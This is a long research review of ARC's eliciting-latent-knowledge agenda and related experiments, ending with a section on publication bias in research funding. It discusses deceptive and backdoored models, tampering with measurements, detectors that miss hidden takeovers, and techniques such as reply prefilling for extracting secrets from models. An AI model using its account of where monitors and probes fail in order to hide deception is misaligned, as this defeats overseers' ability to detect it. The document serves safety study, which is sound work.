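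The contest left a useful public record, since a researcher with an idea similar to a submitted proposal can look up why it fails. The 32 prizes are a poor measure of how close anyone came to solving ELK, because a proposal could win by forcing the breaker to think of a new counterexample, even if the breaker then thought of one.

### From honest answers to normal reasons

Later that year ARC changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed looking for the reason behind a prediction instead of training a reporter to answer questions. Researchers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it really is safe. They would then explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases, and check whether the same explanation applied in each new case. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection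 (MAD), is meant to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for an identical-looking fake between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and made a copy. Since the normal explanation fails, a good detector would raise an alarm even though the video looks normal.

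ARC also stated the task more abstractly. Let f(x) be a number that a model produces for input x, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector must determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted cases and how much comes from something new.

This approach avoids the human simulator because nobody trains a reporter to match human answers. However, it only raises an alarm and doesn't answer the owner's questions, and it needs a set of cases without tampering. ARC hoped it would also catch deceptive alignment, since a model that behaves well to get through training and badly afterwards would be using different mechanisms. In Lakatos's terms, the change was theoretically progressive, because one method was now supposed to detect several kinds of failure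 that ARC had not designed its reporters to detect.

All of this depended on a notion of explanation that nobody had. ARC wanted something like the informal arguments that mathematicians use before they have a proof, since it didn't expect to prove that a network's weights make diamonds stay where they are. For example, near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently, the chance that both are prime would be about one in (ln N)², and the sum of these chances over all N is infinite. Mathematicians have long taken this kind of argument as good evidence that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. ARC called these heuristic arguments and tried to give them a formal theory in a paper on the presumption of independence that it described as "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

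ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The remaining task was to find explanations for real models, and ARC warned that there was "a good chance that it won't be possible" by this plan or any other. It also suggested experiments, such as detecting the inputs that set off a secret trigger in a model, and researchers have since tested related methods on language models.

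### An insider's objections

By 2024, ARC had published several pieces of research, and Hilton wrote an overview to explain the "more unified research vision" behind them. ARC planned to build an explanation of a model while training it, then use the explanation for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and low probability estimation. The latter means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in a practical number of test runs. ARC hoped that these would lead to solutions to both ELK and deceptive alignment.

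David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published three posts about it after leaving. He gave the full plan a roughly 0% chance of working, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought the work might produce something useful along the way.

He also said that ARC had never written down many of the key questions it was working on, so the public, including potential job applicants, knew little about the agenda. He partly blamed himself. Soon after joining, he had volunteered to write about it, with ARC's support, but he kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan to Christiano and Mark Xu's satisfaction. If a full-time researcher couldn't understand the plan well enough to describe it after more than a year of conversations, a funder had little hope of doing so from the published posts.

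Matolcsi raised several theoretical problems, but he worried more that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

Matolcsi also expected MAD to raise false alarms whenever something harmless but new happened. Suppose no thief in the trusted cases ever used nanobots. Then a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but it is hard to say whether it is safe for the normal reason. Others at ARC agreed that such an outlandish case might set off a false alarm, but Matolcsi thought it could happen whenever a thief brought an unfamiliar drill.

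ARC had an idea for telling harmless novelty from tampering: remove half the steps of the AI's plan and check whether the cameras still agree. If the plan was honest, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same empty pedestal. If the plan was to fool the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another doesn't. Matolcsi thought this was clever but gave a case where it fails. If a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half the AI's steps lets the thief rig half the cameras. The pictures then contradict each other, and the test wrongly flags an honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution to it when he left.

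Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as given, it will never expose a model that is only pretending. ARC had no rule for telling the two kinds of fact apart, and Matolcsi thought ARC was putting the question off because nobody knew how to make progress on it.

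Hilton replied in the comments that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. He based his own case on a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that could be applied convincingly to neural networks. He expected this to be useful for something, even if ARC later revised its plans for MAD and low probability estimation. Matolcsi replied that this goal would run into the same problem with unexplained facts. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. He still thought it easier to develop explanations first, but agreed that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

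Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director. He wrote that ARC's answers had become "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" over the previous year, which he welcomed because ARC would succeed or fail sooner. In 2025, ARC would have let an explanation take some results of pure calculation as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, it should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. It will take facts as given only when they describe data from the outside world.

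Christiano pointed out that ARC can therefore no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by calling the behaviour a brute fact. He admitted that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious, but thought they moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi, the critic who knew the plan best, said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond, so he has not said whether the new version answers his objections.

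### Competing with random samples

Christiano's confidence comes largely from a conjecture that ARC adopted in 2025, the matching sampling principle (MSP). Eric Neyman explained it in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), starting from the problem of estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. The simplest method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, this takes around 10¹⁸ runs.

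Suppose someone looks inside the system and finds that a catastrophe requires three conditions at once. The conditions are independent, and each holds in one run in a million. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Knowing the structure reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of more than 300 billion.

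The MSP is a more modest claim, that an estimate based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. Averaging the outputs from 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. Under the MSP, every type of network has an estimator that can match this. The estimator may need an explanation for each particular set of weights, at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over random questions about the network.

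The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has ten on-off inputs, and so 1,024 possible input combinations. An initial analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 combinations that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern corrects its estimate only for the combinations checked, and returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1. This is a sensible way to treat a model that might behave well only when people test it. The estimator may return 1 only once it has an explanation of why the output is always 1.

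Neyman admitted that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though he said its researchers have strong enough opinions about the word to guide their work. He also thinks that if an estimator does worse than sampling even with an explanation, the explanation must have left out some of the structure. On that view, no single failure could refute the MSP, much as the physicist in Lakatos's story could always suggest a new reason why nobody had found his planet. Claims about particular kinds of network are much easier to test, because anyone can check whether a given algorithm beats sampling on them.

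ARC's best result is one of these and concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the totals through a fixed function. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. ARC's algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages, variances and correlations. It then uses the weights to estimate these statistics after each layer in turn, up to the output. Tracking more complicated correlations makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

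In 2025, Neyman reported that the algorithm competed with sampling in experiments and that ARC had a sketch of a proof. The theorem, published in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, holds on average over random weights as the network's width goes to infinity. Lakatos would have counted this as a success, since ARC said what it expected to prove and then proved it. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since started a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks.

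A network with random weights has not learned anything, though, so there is nothing in it to explain, and ARC's estimator uses no explanation in this case. The theorem does not establish whether anyone can find the explanations that trained networks would need. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own standard. He was referring to AlgZoo, a set of networks trained on small algorithmic tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

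### Where the plan stood in 2026

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, another of ARC's five researchers, describes what the research still lacks, speaking only for himself. He outlines a pipeline that begins by recording the structure that forms in a model during training. An estimator uses that structure to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and developers then train the model to minimize that estimate.

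Winer lists MAD, which had been central to ARC's plan for ELK more than three years earlier, as an "optional" ingredient. He writes that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but MAD is mostly "on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models do well in training.

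Other parts of the pipeline are also at an early stage. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a trained network's structure into something an estimator can use, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, although he thinks this has recently become a set of well-defined technical questions. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to.

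Christiano published new forecasts in *Returning to ARC*. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In a footnote, he defines these goals as finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He splits the plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanations is not much harder than training the networks.

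He adds that if ARC is going to fail, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The 12 months end in 2027. He doesn't give a number for this probability or say which result would convince him. But he told a reader that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does, and that condition is definite enough for an outsider to check.

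The 50% estimate in 2021 was the chance that anyone could ever solve ELK in the worst case, while the 10% estimate in 2026 is the chance that ARC will achieve a particular set of goals in time, so the drop shouldn't be read as a loss of confidence. The 10–20% that Matolcsi heard from his colleagues is more comparable to the 2026 estimate, and by that comparison little has changed. Christiano thinks a 10% chance is worth taking because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work will reduce that risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

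### Sharper claims or a different problem?

ARC's supporters can say that its changes have made the agenda much easier to test. Neyman wrote that before the MSP, ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". In the builder-breaker game, the researchers decided for themselves whether a counterexample worked. Now they can test whether an algorithm is more accurate than sampling. In 2025, ARC also named several unsolved problems, including random versions of recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, and of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Funders can later check whether ARC has solved them. The order of work is also reasonable, because ARC warned in 2022 that finding explanations might be impossible, and it is now working on that step before spending more time on the steps that depend on it.

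A sceptic can reply that the original question was whether the diamond is still in the vault, while ARC's main theorem is about the average output of untrained networks. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a similar move from that task to theoretical work on simpler, random networks. *Returning to ARC* doesn't mention ELK by name, though readers do in the comments.

One of Christiano's answers in those comments supports the sceptic, perhaps more than he intended. A reader asked how ARC's methods would reveal that a model had stopped trying to do its job. Christiano replied that you could use the estimator to predict how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that this probability would jump when the model tried to take over, unless the takeover was so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. That exception corresponds to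 the thief who rigs the camera, the case for which ARC posed ELK in the first place. To handle it, ARC would have to pick out the diamond itself as the cause of what the cameras normally show. Christiano calls his ideas for doing this "far from a complete story". He also thinks that if ARC had an estimator that could predict what investigations would find, it would already have overcome the core difficulties of alignment.

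Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different parts of the agenda. ARC's claims about estimating what networks do have become more precise since 2025, and one is now a theorem, but its claims about detecting a hidden theft are no more precise than they were in 2022. Whether the progress on estimation will help with detection depends on results for trained networks, and ARC and its critic have named almost the same test. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases.

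## What did experiments on eliciting latent knowledge find?

While ARC worked on theory, researchers at universities, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the non-profit EleutherAI tested their ideas on existing language models. To evaluate a method, they needed a model that encoded one answer internally but gave another, and they needed to know the right answer themselves. Their experiments therefore all use questions people can check as stand-ins for questions they can't.

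### Truth without labels

If people can't label the hard cases, one option is to do without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for truth inside a model using the fact that, on any topic, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out twice, once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", run both texts through the model and record the activations. The two texts differ in their last word, and also in that one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns what remains into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes"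 and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Training uses no correct answers. The trained probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true, and for their main results the researchers used whichever labelling scored higher.

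Across ten datasets, CCS answered correctly 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the trained probe.

A smaller test bears more directly on ELK. The researchers began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to try to make the model give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse, but the researchers could observe this in only one model.

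Burns and colleagues also stated the assumption CCS depended on, that few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in the way that truth is. Critics therefore knew that finding many other such features would count against the method.

### Bananas and sheds

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the formula equally well. The proof builds a probe from an arbitrary feature, such as whether the question contains the letter k. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero, just as they would be for a probe that detected truth perfectly.

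The researchers pointed out that the proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and tested whether probes could separate positive reviews from negative ones. CCS and two simpler methods that didn't use labels did this well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as chance. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

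In a more natural version of the experiment, a character called Alice gives an opinion of each film, positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For one model with extra training to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion forcefully.

The Alice experiment matters more to ELK than the banana experiment, because a probe that reports what somebody in the text believes closely resembles the human simulator, the bad reporter in ARC's vault story. Farquhar and colleagues expected methods after CCS to have the same problem, since a model may represent another person's knowledge with the same structure as its own. They published their experiments as sanity checks for future methods, so anyone who proposes a successor knows in advance which results would count against it.

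The 2022 accuracy figures held up, but the explanation for them failed. Farquhar's team also got high scores on ordinary prompts. By one earlier estimate, a standard technique that just picks out the direction of greatest variation does 97–98% as well as CCS, so the consistency formula may contribute very little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the method, states its hidden assumption that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference must be knowledge. That is often true, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

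### Quirky models

Film reviews are also a limited test because nothing leads the model to say anything false about them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give false answers in some contexts. They trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. Alice is reliable in this experiment, so the model answers correctly when her name appears in the prompt. When Bob's name appears, it makes a systematic mistake. Asked to check an addition, Bob accepts the result only if its first digit is one too high. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it is in the eastern hemisphere. Bob's rule gives the right answer on many questions, so reversing his answers would not recover the truth.

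The hardest test mimics the vault owner's situation. The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where people could plausibly check the answers, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The true answer and the model's output differ only on Bob's questions, so a probe trained on Alice's could learn to track either.

Most probes tracked the truth. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average and one trained on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe tested scored 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When it didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, it recovered 89% of the gap. Probes on the network's middle layers did best, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

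CCS recovered 54%. When the researchers trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones that nobody could label, the figure fell to 15%, even though the method was meant to learn from unlabelled questions. The results also depended on how the prompts were worded. On one model, Mistral 7B, mixing ten or more prompt styles cut the average recovery from 63% to 41%.

The team also tried a simple version of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). They recorded the normal range of the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question on which the outputs fell far outside it. The detector was built without any examples from Bob, yet it separated his hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

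This careful design includes a floor, a ceiling and a comparison with random probes, so readers can see how far each method falls short. Mallen and colleagues did not say what score would count as failure.

### Reading the name

EleutherAI, where two of the four authors worked, then re-examined the 0.95 result. In the original test, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could score perfectly by checking for the name. *MAD research update* describes a harder version with 16 names that play Alice's role and 16 that play Bob's. The detectors learned what was normal from four of the Alice-like names, and the test included the other twelve.

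Scores fell on most tasks. The team tried many new detectors on Mistral 7B. The best scored 0.87 when it had to judge each case as it arrived, as it would to stop a theft in progress, and 0.94 when it could first study the whole batch of test cases.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Detection was nearly perfect on some, but every method did poorly on science questions and on judging the sentiment of reviews. Methods based on activations also failed at deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More than 95% of the easy science answers were "true" and more than 95% of the hard ones were "false", a flaw that may explain the poor results on those questions.

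EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer consistently beat methods that use only the activations. The team had put particular hope in these detectors, which came closest, of everything it tried, to identifying why the model gave its output.

In the first update, the team also announced that it was holding back two Llama models as a final test. It didn't predict a score, but it chose the test before publishing a result on it. Most retrospectives and negative results in alignment lack even a test chosen in advance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors did about as well as before on arithmetic and poorly on everything else. The team called the results "discouraging" and made MAD a lower priority, but said it might return with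 a "compelling and significantly novel approach".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later published the scores for each task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table shows some of these scores, averaged over all the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Northern hemisphere or not | 0.80 | 0.52 |
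| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures have plausible explanations. Llama had never properly learned Bob's habits on the hemisphere task, the science questions or the sentence task, so there was little for a detector to find. On city populations, all of Alice's easy answers were "true" and none of the hard ones were, although Mistral's detectors worked despite the same imbalance. Neither explanation fits the sentiment task, where Llama did answer differently for Bob and the answers were reasonably balanced, yet the best single detector scored only 0.74.

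Scores from quite different detectors also rose and fell together across tasks, with correlations as high as 0.99 between one based on sparse autoencoders and one based on raw activations. The detectors generally worked when the model's activations for Alice were far from those for Bob, and failed when the two were close. Johnston and colleagues, who presented the study at a workshop, concluded that such methods might be suitable when the stakes are low. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the original study and this one, so at least one funder could compare the original 0.95 with the later results.

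### Faking the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to ARC's story than the experiments with Bob, who makes mistakes but doesn't tamper with cameras. It turned the story into short computer programs, each of which starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then run some code, and three measurements report how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shininess and description measurements to give their usual readings, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements look normal even though the diamond is gone.

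The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and asked whether anyone could turn it into a detector of real diamonds. A detector could learn from simple programs that never involve tampering, but it had only the measurements for the complicated ones.

Three other datasets follow the same pattern. In one, an AI in a story has to make a profit and may decide to deceive the auditor. Another is an admittedly convoluted text-editing exercise. The last contains functions that pass all their test cases, though some of the functions are wrong.

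One of the better ideas was to learn from failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements show a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. The probe did better than the simple baselines on the vault, the stories and the edited texts. It was the best method on the stories, where the baselines either failed or tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

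Four techniques beat the baselines on the vault task, but it is hard to tell by how much. Roger and colleagues write in the text that none performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers, but their summary table lists all four as doing so.

No method beat the baselines on the faulty functions, the dataset the researchers considered closest to a problem programmers will actually face. They considered the vault the least realistic. The models may have lacked the knowledge the methods were meant to extract, since they were also bad at predicting the test results and couldn't judge the functions well even with the true answers to learn from. The failure therefore doesn't show that the methods work only on toy problems.

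Results were easier to judge here than in most of this work, because a technique failed if it couldn't beat the baselines and succeeded if it matched the labelled probe. The researchers tuned their techniques without looking at the true answers, but they used those answers to choose which techniques to present in the main text. This makes the reported results look slightly better than a newcomer should expect.

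### Lies and secrets

Researchers have also tried to detect lying itself. A team at Anthropic had built probes to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Johnston's team tried something similar on the quirky models, using a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral, much worse than Anthropic's probes had done on sleeper agents. Bob follows a bad rule and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate lies, but it does show that a probe that catches one kind of falsehood may miss another.

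In 2025 a group that included researchers from Anthropic trained models to deny knowing something they knew. An early version, described in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), hinted at a secret word but never said it. Both ordinary prompting tricks and interpretability tools uncovered the word.

That October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of secret. One model follows a coded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the code means. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, is given the kind of secret to look for and has to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the help of an elicitation technique.

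The most effective techniques were among the crudest. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy applied mostly to its own side of the conversation. When the auditor asked directly, these techniques exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, helped less, because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, where these tools look for it.

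The secret word was much harder to get this time, and hardly any technique helped when the auditor asked for it directly. Results improved when the auditor combined the other techniques with asking for the word in another language. In a footnote, the team corrects an earlier draft's results for the interpretability tools. It had trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret in unrelated model activity and made the tools "unrealistically effective" at finding the word. The footnote is easy to miss, but anyone using the draft's figures to choose between methods would have needed the correction.

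Cywiński and colleagues compared every technique with an auditor who saw only the exchange, and they tuned on separate examples, but they set no threshold for success in advance. They list serious limits. Each model learned its secret in a single round of training, and a model that learned one more gradually might hide it better. A person might also learn the secret by chatting with the model for longer, which would make the techniques unnecessary.

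Work in 2026 has moved towards having a model give the explanations. Several groups have trained separate models to translate activations into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states. Both approaches produce a reporter in ARC's sense, so ARC's original question of whether training favours an honest reporter applies to both.

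The new methods' scores in *MechELK* (2026) shouldn't be compared with the older scores from Mallen's team until someone has checked that both come from the same test. *MechELK* uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks, but it describes 1,200 factual questions and models that have learned to answer them incorrectly. Mallen's team released 12 datasets, and its models go wrong only when the name "Bob" is in the prompt.

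### What a test can rule out

By ARC's worst-case standard, one clean failure is enough to rule out a particular method. CCS failed in this way when two words were added to film reviews. The sentiment task probably also rules out detectors that measure distance from normal activity. One success is not enough to show that a method meets the standard, because the method could still fail in cases that nobody tried.

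The successes so far also come from easy versions of the problem. In its 2022 post on anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center suggested some toy versions of ELK, including a small grid with a robot, a robber and a diamond on a pressure plate. It expected them to be relatively easy, since there was little reason for the human simulator to be simpler to learn than the honest translator, and "simply training a distinguisher should work". The quirky models were easy in much the same way. Nobody fooled the people who labelled Alice's answers, and a person could always put the truth into words. People who think ELK is very hard and people who think it is nearly solved would both have expected the probes to do reasonably well, so by Lakatos's standard the result doesn't count much in favour of either view.

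The secret-keeping models resemble the vault scenario even less, because an auditor who gets the answer "gold" can check whether it fits the hints, while the vault's owner would have to trust the reporter's answer without any such check.

The question in ELK is whether any method exists, and the failure of particular methods can't settle that. EleutherAI also tested statistics about activations rather than the explanations that ARC's version of mechanistic anomaly detection calls for. ARC can fairly set the discouraging results aside for these reasons, but it could dismiss any experiment the same way until somebody can explain a trained network.

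In the same 2022 post, Christiano proposed a stronger test, in which a defender commits to a method for detecting hidden triggers before an attacker decides how to plant one in the model. He wrote that if the defender could reliably win, it would be "a meaningful update" about whether anyone can tell different mechanisms apart inside a model. None of these experiments let an attacker respond to a detection method already fixed. EleutherAI's test on Llama came closest, because the team had largely settled on its detectors before trying them on this held-out model, where they failed at everything except arithmetic.

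## What does the public record leave out?

EleutherAI reported that most of its detectors had failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Other groups may have tried similar detectors, got similar results and published nothing, and a funder can't know how many did. An agenda with few published failures may be doing well, or its researchers may not be publishing their failures. Researchers in some other fields have measured how many failures go unpublished and found large numbers.

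### Measured rates

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, which they accept or reject based on a study's plan, before anyone knows the results. A failed hypothesis therefore can't keep the study from being published. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists may save riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which would explain part of the gap. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both could plausibly explain it.

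Stronger evidence comes from a programme that archives every study it runs, published or not. Sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, it runs survey experiments for social scientists who win a competitive review. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what happened to 221 of these experiments, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 that they could not otherwise trace. About 60% of the experiments with strong results had been published, but only 20% of those with null results, in which most or all of the hypotheses failed. 65% of the null results had never been written up.

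Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published. Researchers had abandoned the rest before any editor saw them. Of 26 researchers who explained why in detail, 15 had assumed that nobody would publish a null result, even if they found it interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. Two researchers whose experiments had failed later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

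*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) carefully examines one small area of machine learning, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. It found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster. In 60 of these, the comparison was unfair. Some papers, for example, timed the standard method at a much higher accuracy than the network achieved, which slowed it down unnecessarily. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method was faster in seven.

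They also checked how often papers report unfavorable comparisons. Researchers in the field know that one popular type of network is slower than standard methods on these problems. Of 60 papers that used it, five mentioned the speed comparison in the abstract and seven mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

Part of this is peculiar to the area because, according to McGreivy and Hakim, many machine learning researchers don't know enough about numerical methods to choose a strong baseline. The figures therefore can't be applied to alignment, and nobody appears to have measured a rate for alignment or for machine learning as a whole. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field should publish more of its failures, and mentions a workshop at a leading conference that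 collects them. The evidence for alignment is anecdotal. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked that they knew of only two negative results on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks.

Alignment researchers can post a failure on a forum without an editor's approval, which should help more failures become public. But if they behave like social scientists, most of their failures are never written up because they decide it isn't worth the effort.

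### When a published failure is good news

Unreported failures make every agenda look better than it is. They do more damage if some teams hide more of their failures than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda is equally likely to be progressive or degenerating. A progressive agenda has a 40% chance of a failure in any given year, and a degenerating one has an 80% chance.

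If there are 100 progressive agendas and 100 degenerating ones, and every team publishes its failures, the funder reads 40 failure reports from the first group and 80 from the second. A failure report therefore raises the chance that an agenda is degenerating from 50% to 80/120, or 67%.

Now suppose that progressive teams publish 90% of their failures and degenerating teams publish 30%. The funder reads 36 reports from progressive agendas and 24 from degenerating ones, so the same report lowers the chance of degeneration to 24/60, or 40%. Of the agendas with no report, 64 are progressive and 76 are degenerating, so the absence of a report raises the chance to 54%.

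| Chance that the agenda is degenerating | After a failure report | After a year of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams publish every failure | 67% | 25% |
| Progressive teams publish 90%, degenerating teams 30% | 40% | 54% |

In general, if progressive teams publish a share p of their failures and degenerating teams a share q, then starting from even odds, the odds of degeneration after a report are

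(0.8 × q) / (0.4 × p) = 2q/p

A failure report is bad news only if q is more than half of p. A funder who doesn't know the ratio of q to p can't tell whether the report is good or bad news, and one who assumes that every team publishes all its results will penalise the wrong teams.

The record also becomes much less informative. With full publication, the funder puts the chance of degeneration at 67% after a report and 25% after a silent year, a gap of 42 percentage points. With selective publication, the gap is only 14 points. The difference between full and selective publication grows over time. If each year is independent, five silent years bring the chance of degeneration below 1% when every team publishes its failures, but raise it to 70% under selective publication.

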